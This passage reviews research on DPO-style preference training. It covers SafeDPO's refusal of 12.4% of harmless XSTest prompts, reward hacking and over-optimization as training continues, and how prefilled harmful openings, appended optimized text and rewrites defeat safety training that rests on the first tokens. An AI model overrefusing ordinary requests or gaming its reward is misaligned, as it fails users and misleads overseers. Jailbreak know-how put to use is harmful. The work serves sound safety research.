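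Flatness and margin are also hard to separate, because the logistic loss flattens as the margin grows. Its curvature with respect to the margin is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. The steepest curvature of the loss fell from 15.0 with DPO to 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO-T, which Yang and colleagues see as a sign that flatter solutions are more robust. Some of this measured flatness may result from wide margins, in which case flatness can't count as an independent explanation of safety.

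The largest gap in the evidence is that no test used harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, and so might one that wrote nonsense. With ShaPO-T, neither judge found an unsafe answer from Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, one of the four outside collections. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones unless we also know how it handles innocent questions about subjects like chemistry or medicine.

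The two studies contradict each other less sharply than their results suggest, because neither varied the margin alone. The first changed the pairs, and the margin changed with them. The second changed the loss, the treatment of doubtful labels and sometimes the source of the labels, along with the margin.

### A target margin only for safe against unsafe

A third method comes closer to setting the margin directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, first correct the training pairs with PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then adds a target margin, Δ, to the pairs that have one safe and one unsafe response:

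loss = −log σ(reward margin − (h_l − h_w) Δ)

Here h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. When both responses are safe, the target is zero and the loss is the standard DPO loss.

The main SafeDPO experiments set Δ to 10 and beta to 0.1. At a reward margin of 5, DPO's weight on the next update has dropped to 0.007, while SafeDPO's is still 0.993. SafeDPO's weight falls to 0.5 only at a margin of 10, when the log-likelihood gap has widened by 100.

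Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal model. After the swaps, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, so the ideal model gives unsafe responses zero probability and its margin is already infinite. Real training never reaches this ideal, so Δ can still affect the result.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same term from a fixed penalty C on unsafe responses. The ideal margin is then the difference in helpfulness plus C, which is finite if people disagree about which response is more helpful. If 69% of people find the harmful answer more helpful, the safe one starts 0.8 behind, so it should win by 9.2 when C is 10 but lose by 0.3 when C is 0.5. A very large C would make the safe answer win in every such case, but Nguyen and colleagues report that it makes training unstable. They therefore use the same swaps as SafeDPO and a moderate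 C.

### How much the target adds

When Kim and colleagues varied SafeDPO's target margin, Δ, from 0 to 20, the share of harmless answers stayed high. Even without a target margin, SafeDPO was about as safe as SafeRLHF, a full RLHF method with a separate model of harm. Raising Δ to 50 made answers less helpful. With a margin that large, training pushes against unsafe responses at nearly full strength for the whole run, which Kim and colleagues say can make a model's text degenerate.

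In SafeDPO, then, most of the safety comes from the corrected pairs. The target did much more when they added it to ordinary DPO and left the pairs uncorrected. They tried this with three sets of preference labels:

| Harmless answers (%) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for helpfulness | 38.6 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Labels for helpfulness, unsafe winners removed | 50.5 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
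| Labels for harmlessness | 76.8 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 93.9 |

The first row overstates the effect of wider margins because some of the gain comes from ignoring bad labels. When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the target becomes −10, which almost switches off training on that pair. This doesn't happen in the second row, because Kim and colleagues had removed all pairs whose preferred response was unsafe. It should be rare in the third, where annotators chose the safer response.

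In those two rows, the target raised the share of harmless answers by 12 and 17 points. With roughly 800 test prompts, neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, hardly changed in the second row and improved in the third. Kim and colleagues call the gains modest because SafeDPO reached 97%, but 93.9% is better than the 89.0% SafeRLHF scored in their main comparison.

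This experiment is the clearest evidence so far that training for a wider reward margin can make a model safer. However, the training and test prompts both came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the result supports wide margins for familiar kinds of request but doesn't show whether they help with unfamiliar ones.

### The same target under attack

The B-DPO study, which includes a test on unfamiliar requests, also trained its three models with SafeDPO. Every harmful prompt in its data already had a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one, so SafeDPO had little to correct and differed from DPO mainly in its target margin. Each table cell gives the share of safe answers before preference training, after DPO and after SafeDPO.

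| Safe answers (%), before / DPO / SafeDPO | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (StrongReject) | 80.5 / 84.0 / 86.5 | 47.1 / 70.3 / 72.2 | 67.5 / 78.9 / 80.5 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 82.5 / 81.5 / 80.5 | 75.0 / 79.0 / 81.5 | 80.5 / 82.0 / 85.5 |
| Requests with optimized text appended | 97.4 / 93.5 / 90.9 | 77.0 / 65.3 / 46.7 | 75.4 / 90.5 / 79.2 |
| Requests that another model rewrites | 58 / 76 / 68 | 32 / 72 / 78 | 44 / 56 / 52 |

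On StrongReject, SafeDPO was about 2 points safer than DPO for each model. When attack text was appended to the prompts, it was less safe for all three, by 3, 19 and 11 points. DPO had already left Qwen and Mistral more vulnerable to this attack than they were before preference training, and SafeDPO made them more vulnerable still. This looks like overfitting, because requiring a larger reward margin made the models safer on plain requests but less safe on disguised ones.

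The result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because Zhao and colleagues built the appended-text attack from only 25 requests, and luck in the search for effective text could explain part of the difference. The rewriting attack used 50 requests, so each counts for 2 percentage points. Against that attack, SafeDPO beat DPO on one model and lost on two. B-DPO did better than both methods against appended text, with 98.6%, 81.8% and 90.9%, though its lead over DPO on Vicuna was under half a percentage point.

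### Harmless requests refused

XSTest also measures excessive caution, with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues ran both parts of the test on their own models. SafeDPO answered every unsafe prompt safely but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. DPO trained on harmlessness labels refused 4% of the harmless prompts and answered 81.5% of the unsafe ones safely. SafeRLHF and two versions of SACPO, another safety method, refused between 1% and 3% of the harmless prompts and answered about 85% of the unsafe ones safely.

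Developers could reasonably disagree about which of these models is better. Kim and colleagues ran this test at only one value of Δ, so we also can't tell whether the target margin caused the refusals. They attribute the refusals to SafeDPO's strict rule that unsafe responses should have zero probability, which applies even when Δ is zero. Repeating XSTest at each value of Δ would have been an easy way to separate the two explanations.

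Human ratings on 100 test questions also show higher safety and lower helpfulness after training. Five annotators judged 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the model before preference training. Many of the questions were harmful, and the annotators had instructions to count a harmful answer as helpful if it gave the user what they asked for, so some loss of helpfulness was intended.

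### Do the rankings themselves transfer?

Ranking tests avoid the problem of excessive refusals because they measure only whether the implicit reward still puts the better response first. Lin and colleagues trained on one of three datasets and tested on five others, and found a small but consistent loss in accuracy for DPO's implicit reward, averaging 3%. On held-back pairs from the training source, a separate reward model beat the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, practically a tie. On the other datasets it won over 90%, which the in-distribution results gave no reason to expect.

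Lin and colleagues ran two further tests, one changing only the prompts and the other only the responses, and the implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both. The weakness also affected later training. When they used each reward to choose new preference pairs for two more rounds of DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

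The weakness that Razin and colleagues found under paraphrase and translation should worry anyone who relies on reward margins for safety, because harmful answers can be worded in many ways. But attackers usually change the prompt, and these tests reworded the answers while keeping the prompts fixed.

Razin and colleagues also proved that a margin on every pair would not be enough to make a model likely to respond correctly. A model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while its probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that initially gave a correct response one time in a billion might still do so less than once in 45,000 attempts. Refusals are rarely that unlikely, but they could be in a format where the model has almost never refused.

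### Margins that rest on the first few tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward margin is also a sum over tokens. The DPO loss doesn't require every token to contribute to that margin. For a harmful request, the easiest way to separate a refusal from a harmful answer is often to change how the model begins its response.

Suppose the refusal begins with "Sorry" and the harmful answer with "Sure". Before training, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2% and "Sure" 90%. Training raises "Sorry" to 98%, lowers "Sure" to one in a million, and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged.

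- change for "Sorry": log 0.98 − log 0.02 = 3.9
- change for "Sure": log 0.000001 − log 0.9 = −13.7
- change in the likelihood gap: 3.9 + 13.7 = 17.6
- reward margin with beta at 0.5: 0.5 × 17.6 = 8.8

At that margin, the weight on the pair's next update is about 0.00015, so further training on the pair would barely change the model. But if an attacker gets the model to output "Sure", the wide margin gives no protection after that, because every later token has the same probability as before training.

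Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, compared the next-token probabilities of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B at each token position before and after safety training. DPO mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals changed them more evenly across positions when the training data included refusals that follow a harmful opening. After such an opening, DPO made the tokens of a safe response less likely than they were in the original model.

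"Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization" attributes this partly to DPO's gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows. Training toward refusal therefore weakens even if most of the margin came from making the harmful answer less likely. The paper's alternative, DOOR, uses two separate loss terms. One trains the model to refuse, including after a partial harmful answer, and its strength stays constant. The other lowers the probability of harmful answers and weakens as they become unlikely. A variant, W-DOOR, puts more weight on the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot".

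All the trained models in this table learned from the extra examples with harmful openings. Each cell gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

| Attack success rate (%), Llama / Gemma | Answer already begun | Optimized text appended | Several turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
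| Fine-tuning on refusals | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

Fine-tuning on refusals uses no dispreferred responses, so it has no margin to widen. It still clearly beat DPO when the attacker had written the start of the answer, and did about as well as DPO against appended text. The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal. When those examples lacked harmful openings, DPO tended to become more vulnerable as the attacker supplied more of the answer. Attacks spread over several turns, which the training data didn't include, still worked about half the time against most of the Llama models.

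DOOR and B-DPO give conflicting explanations of what is wrong with DPO. For most harmful prompts, B-DPO would reduce the push toward the refusal and increase the push against the harmful answer, since the refusal tends to have the higher score. DOOR instead keeps the push toward the refusal constant. Both papers report safer models than DPO produces. They used different models, data and tests, so both results could be right, but the two explanations can't both be the main reason that DPO falls short.

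Zhao and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and most of the added robustness came in the first. If DPO's margins kept widening after that, it probably did little for safety. Refusals on XSTest did not rise with longer training and often fell. The refusal rates are hard to interpret because it is unclear which prompts they cover. Llama's rate was 45.6% after DPO, compared with 40.9% for the original model. Those rates are surprisingly high if they cover only harmless prompts. If they cover all 450 prompts in XSTest, they are close to the 44% that a model would score by refusing exactly the 200 unsafe ones.

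## Measurements of calibration and diversity

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward margin gives the probability that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring response, which researchers can check against people's actual choices. A margin of 3 gives a probability of 95%. If only 70% of people prefer that response, the margin is too wide and should be about 0.85. A reward model can make this mistake on every pair and still rank the two responses in each pair correctly, so measuring ranking accuracy doesn't detect it.

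Calibration is the match between numbers like these and the facts. Papers on preference training use the word in three senses:

- Preference calibration: the predicted chance that people prefer a response matches the share who do.
- Answer calibration: the model's confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right.
- Scale calibration: implicit rewards match true rewards in size, not only in order.

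### Near-certain verdicts on ties

Preference calibration is easiest to test on ties. If two responses are equally good, about half of people should prefer each, so the ideal margin is log(0.5/0.5), or zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues built such pairs from machine translations in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). They used a multilingual model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, to translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, and scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, in which they marked the slightly higher-scoring one as preferred.

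The researchers ran DPO with and without the tied pairs, then measured margins on new sentences. The table gives results for a beta of 0.1, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs | Ties with a predicted preference of 30 to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) | 33% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) | 62% |
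| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) | 72% |

Even when the training data contained only clear pairs, the average margin on ties was close to zero, because large positive margins canceled large negative ones. Margins of around 13 in either direction were common, and a margin of 13 means a predicted preference of 99.9998%. Adding ties to the training data cut the standard deviation from 13.2 to 4.8, but well over a third of ties still had a strong predicted preference for one response.

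Chen, Yang and colleagues write that the model trained on clear pairs "overwhelmingly" gave ties a preference near 0% or 100%. That description fits the runs with a larger beta better. At a beta of 1, only 13% of ties had a predicted preference between 30% and 70%, compared with a third at a beta of 0.1. The ties were also identified by an automatic score, BLEURT, rather than by people, so some of the wide margins may reflect real differences that BLEURT missed.

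On two translation tasks and one summarization task, plain DPO did best when trained only on clear pairs, and adding ties made it worse. DPO-RK, which uses Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of paired comparisons to give ties their own probability, avoided this drop. For a clear pair, its loss is the DPO loss with a target margin of log 3, or about 1.1. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero and rises on both sides, so training pushes wide margins back toward zero. SA-DPO's small targets for near-synonyms don't do this. DPO-RK reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model, although its margins on clear translation pairs were only about a third as wide. Most of the width of DPO's margins doesn't seem to have improved the translations.

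### How researchers measure confidence in answers

Researchers usually summarize answer calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of [ share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence| ]

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and it answers the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%.

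A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 25% and is right a quarter of the time, its ECE is zero. Some papers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the rewards. They made two copies of each response and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. One of these reward models was the implicit reward of a DPO model, so some of a reward margin can come from how confident a response sounds.

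Leng and colleagues have weaker evidence that RLHF then makes models overconfident. They say that PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama-3-8B it lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B without step-by-step reasoning, it raised the ECE in five of six, by less than two points each time. One version of their method, which adjusts the reward according to the confidence the model states, did improve calibration, lowering Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 17% to 5%.

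### Repairing confidence after DPO

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that overconfidence spreads from preference pairs to other questions. DPO makes a model favor the preferred response more strongly than people do. On a multiple-choice question, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

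Their repair is ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. Across four models, it lowered the ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. The table shows the three models trained with DPO, before and after the repair.

| Before / after repair (%) | ECE, familiar question sets | ECE, new question set | Accuracy, familiar question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 / 2.4 | 12.1 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 64.1 |
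| Olmo2-7B | 15.6 / 5.4 | 13.3 / 2.3 | 62.1 / 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 / 6.5 | 13.2 / 4.2 | 63.3 / 65.1 |

The repair didn't damage the models' preferences. The share of UltraFeedback pairs in which they chose the better response rose slightly, for example from 73.0% to 74.6% for the Llama model. Good ranking therefore doesn't require overconfident answers. But these numbers compare models before and after the repair, not before and after DPO, and the paper doesn't relate the ECE to the size of the margin. The paper's proposed cause of the overconfidence is plausible, but the repair would probably work whatever the cause.

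Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven benchmarks using supervised fine-tuning (SFT, ordinary training on example answers), GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) and DPO. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

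| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute SFT's advantage to its loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The DPO loss depends only on how probabilities change relative to each other, so it does not push them to match those frequencies.

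DPO improved the ECE and worsened only the AUROC, although the abstract says it degraded the reliability of confidence. The AUROC fell most on GSM8K's math problems, from 0.773 to 0.629. The researchers credit the better ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA's trivia questions the ECE dropped from 25.5% to 17.2% even though accuracy fell by a point. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so DPO may have trained this kind of confidence directly. This study didn't measure reward margins either, and because its starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, it doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

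### Rewards on the right scale

To prevent likelihood displacement, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add a term to the DPO loss that ties each implicit reward to a fixed value. Ideally that value would be the response's true reward. Because most datasets record only which response won, they use +½ for every preferred response and −½ for every dispreferred one. Let u be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The loss is then

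loss = −log σ(u_w − u_l) + (u_w − 1/(2β))² + (u_l + 1/(2β))²

With beta at 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the dispreferred one. In the earlier worked example, the log-probabilities of the displaced pair fell by 5 and 22. The resulting margin of 1.7 gives a low DPO loss, but Cal-DPO would push both log-probabilities back up, the preferred one by 10 and the dispreferred one by 17. IPO sets a target only for the difference between them, so the preferred response's log-probability could keep falling.

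Xiao, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with Cal-DPO, tracking the rewards of preferred and rejected responses and the margin between them. The margin widened steadily under both methods. The reward of preferred responses fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 28.1% before preference training to 21.8% after DPO but rose to 34.9% after Cal-DPO, so a widening margin can accompany either a loss or a gain in accuracy. On HH-RLHF conversations, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's 69.3% of the time after DPO and 73.5% after Cal-DPO.

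Cal-DPO's rewards are calibrated only in a loose sense. Every pair gets a target margin of 1, which implies that 73% of people prefer the chosen response, whether the real share is 51% or 99%.

Training also can't reach these targets for responses in general. A rise of 5 in log-probability makes a response e^5, or about 148, times as likely. Probabilities sum to one, so this can happen to all good responses only if the reference model gave them a combined probability of less than 1 in 148. If the reference model already refuses a kind of harmful request 20% of the time, training can make refusals at most five times as likely overall. It can still reach the target on the refusals in the training data, but only by favoring their wording over that of other refusals, which would be overfitting that the training curves can't show.

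### How a 60/40 split becomes 98 to 2

A model can have a perfectly calibrated margin and still almost always write the answer most people prefer. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A.

- difference in reward: log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405
- change in the odds of A with beta at 0.1: e^(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58
- probability of A if the reference model was evenly split: 58 / 59 = 98%

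The reward margin is 0.405, so the predicted preference for A is 60%, which matches people's actual preference. But the ideal model divides the reward by beta, which is 0.1 here, and this raises people's odds to the tenth power. The table shows how often a model that began evenly split would choose A.

| Share of people who prefer A | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
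| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO and attribute the sameness of these models' outputs to it. When they asked a DPO model for short stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name. They suggest that even between two synonyms, the optimal model would choose one nearly every time. The formula supports this only if people prefer one synonym at least slightly and beta is small. At a beta of 0.01, the lowest value they describe as typical, a 52% preference for one synonym would make the model choose it 99.97% of the time.

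The calculation also assumes that the training data reflects the 60/40 split. If each pair has only one verdict, the ideal model never writes the losing answer. Even with label smoothing, a small beta would concentrate probability on the winning answer. Low diversity is therefore poor evidence that margins are too wide, since a small beta can cause it even when the margin is correct.

### Splitting the penalty in two

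RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the model writes. It has two parts:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy is high when the model writes things the reference model finds unlikely. Entropy is high when the model's responses vary. The penalty therefore does two jobs, keeping the model close to its reference and keeping its output varied, and beta sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own setting in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximizes

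reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. In the 60/40 example, the odds of A become 1.5^(1/α), so the model picks A 88% of the time when α is 0.2 and 60% of the time when α is 1.

A larger α increases variety, but it also weakens the reference model's influence on which responses are likely. Suppose the reference model makes a sensible response 1,000 times as likely as a garbled one, and people's preferences favor neither. With β at 0.1, the ideal ratio is still 1,000 when α is 0.1, but it falls to about 32 when α is 0.2 and to 2 when α is 1. This helps explain why quality fell at the highest settings.

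Like DPO, SPL can train directly on pairs:

loss = −log σ( α × likelihood gap − β × reference model's likelihood gap )

In the first worked example, the reference model's gap is −2, and DPO reaches a margin of 0.8 when the trained model's gap is 6. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ in SPL equals 0.8 at a gap of only 3. SPL can therefore represent the same preference with a model that favors one response less strongly.

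The researchers trained Mistral-7B models with DPO and SPL. The usual way to get more varied output from a DPO model is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of measures. Plain DPO was still best on easy and medium math problems, but SPL beat it by 10% on the hardest GSM8K problems, where a model gets credit if any of 128 attempts is right.

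SPL also provides better evidence than the repair study about what causes overconfidence. Slocum and colleagues varied α during preference training and then tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When α equaled β, which makes SPL the same as DPO, ECE was higher than before preference training. As α rose, ECE fell below its starting level, while accuracy stayed similar. They didn't report margins, so the result links overconfidence to the sharpness of the objective and not to margin width.

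### Which training stage removes the diversity

DPO is often not the main cause of lost diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the diversity of the base model, which has only been pre-trained.

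| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In the Think model, SFT caused nearly all the loss of diversity. Its 2.3 million training examples came from only two teacher models, which were similar, so copying them left little variety. The Instruct model was trained on a wider mix of sources and kept more diversity through SFT, but DPO then removed much of it. The two rows are not independent, because SFT for the Instruct model started from the Think model after its own SFT. This second round restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

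Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO had little effect on the Think model because little diversity was left to remove. They suggest that its paired responses were already alike and so produced weak updates. The DPO weight can't explain the weak updates, since it starts out the same for every pair. The DPO datasets also differed, because the Instruct set included extra conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. On three math and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think model's diversity.

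Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 57 to 64% on math and 83% on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions. The researchers compared whole training stages rather than margins, so the results can't show whether runs with wider margins lost more variety.

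SFT doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. They compared how often two answers from the model matched with how often two people's answers did. Before fine-tuning, for three of the models, answers typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. One model got worse with a small number of examples before it improved with more. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median for every model and survey was within 10% of the human level.

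More data wouldn't remove the sharpening in DPO in the same way, because the ideal solution is itself sharpened. In the 60/40 example, two people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two answers from the ideal DPO model agree 97% of the time, 1.9 times the human rate.

### Refusals, where variety is a risk

Developers want this sharpening when a request is clearly dangerous. Suppose 95% of people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. A model that matched them exactly would give the harmful answer one time in 20, and an attacker who asked ten times would have a 40% chance of getting it at least once. With beta at 0.1 and a reference model that refuses half the time, the ideal DPO model would give the harmful answer about one time in six trillion. The wording of the refusal can still vary. A general diversity score doesn't separate variation in wording from variation in the decision to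 refuse, so it could fall just because a model has started refusing reliably.

The model refuses a borderline request 98% of the time if 60% of people think it should, but only 2% of the time if 40% do. A modest shift in who does the labeling could therefore almost completely reverse its behavior. Whether that is acceptable depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this may be random error. Following the majority removes mistakes if the disagreement is random error, but it disregards the views of a large minority if the disagreement is real.

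Sharpening also makes errors consistent. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's single most likely one, because the models converged on the misconception. A model that has converged on complying with an unfamiliar kind of harmful request would do so just as consistently. The study's 15 tasks include no test of refusals, so it did not measure how often this happens with dangerous requests.

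## Experiments on reward hacking and lost skills as training continues

To find when longer training starts to do harm, researchers test a model several times during training, or train it repeatedly with different limits on how far it can move from its reference model. Comparisons of finished models can't show this point. Researchers look for reward hacking, which here means that the training score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure does not. If quality falls while the score rises, the model is over-optimized.

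A reward margin can grow this way through a change in length alone. Suppose the dispreferred response stops after 100 tokens and the preferred one continues to 200. Before training, the model has a 20% chance of stopping at token 100. Training lowers that chance to 1% and changes nothing else.

- change for the dispreferred response: log 0.01 − log 0.20 = −3.0
- change for the preferred response: log 0.99 − log 0.80 = 0.2
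- reward margin with beta at 0.1: 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32

The margin is now positive, although the model has learned only to write longer answers. If people in this dataset usually prefer longer answers, favoring length will also rank most held-out pairs correctly.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Human judgments are too expensive for tracing over-optimization in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimized language models against these smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

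For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score well:

true score = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to zero at 55. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping, because it halted the model sooner on the same curve without improving the true score at a given KL divergence.

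Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If the model's score were the true score plus such noise, with the same variance as the true score, half of each gain would be real and quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution, or the reward model must make some other kind of error.

### The same curve without a reward model

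In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward hacking also occurs with methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

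As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. When beta allowed large departures from the reference model, most runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1B model started over-optimizing almost immediately, and the larger models were less prone to it.

IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC did, and it over-optimized less. At 6.9B parameters, it showed little or no decline. This supports using a finite target margin, but SLiC's loss also has a finite target, and SLiC over-optimized about as much as DPO. IPO's advantage may therefore come from pulling margins back when they exceed the target. Developers still have to choose beta carefully, because a small beta makes even IPO's fixed target extreme.

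One reason for the decline is that the losses don't control the probability of responses outside the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that writes each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C, which may be a very bad response. Likelihood displacement is possible for the same reason.

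They also measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward. It predicted the reward best in the weakest model and in runs kept close to the reference model, so reliance on length is not just a sign of training for too long. A length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but didn't stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

### How much optimization the data can support

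A developer with more comparisons should be able to optimize further before quality suffers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, worked out how much further. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√( the smaller of log M and K )

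The reasoning starts from choosing the best of N responses. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best response is about s√(2 log N) above average, and a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of about log N from the original model. A divergence of K therefore gives a gain of about s√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a gain much above s√(2 log 2M), however large K is. The full bound also accounts for only some of those responses being relevant to any one prompt.

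Under this law, ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

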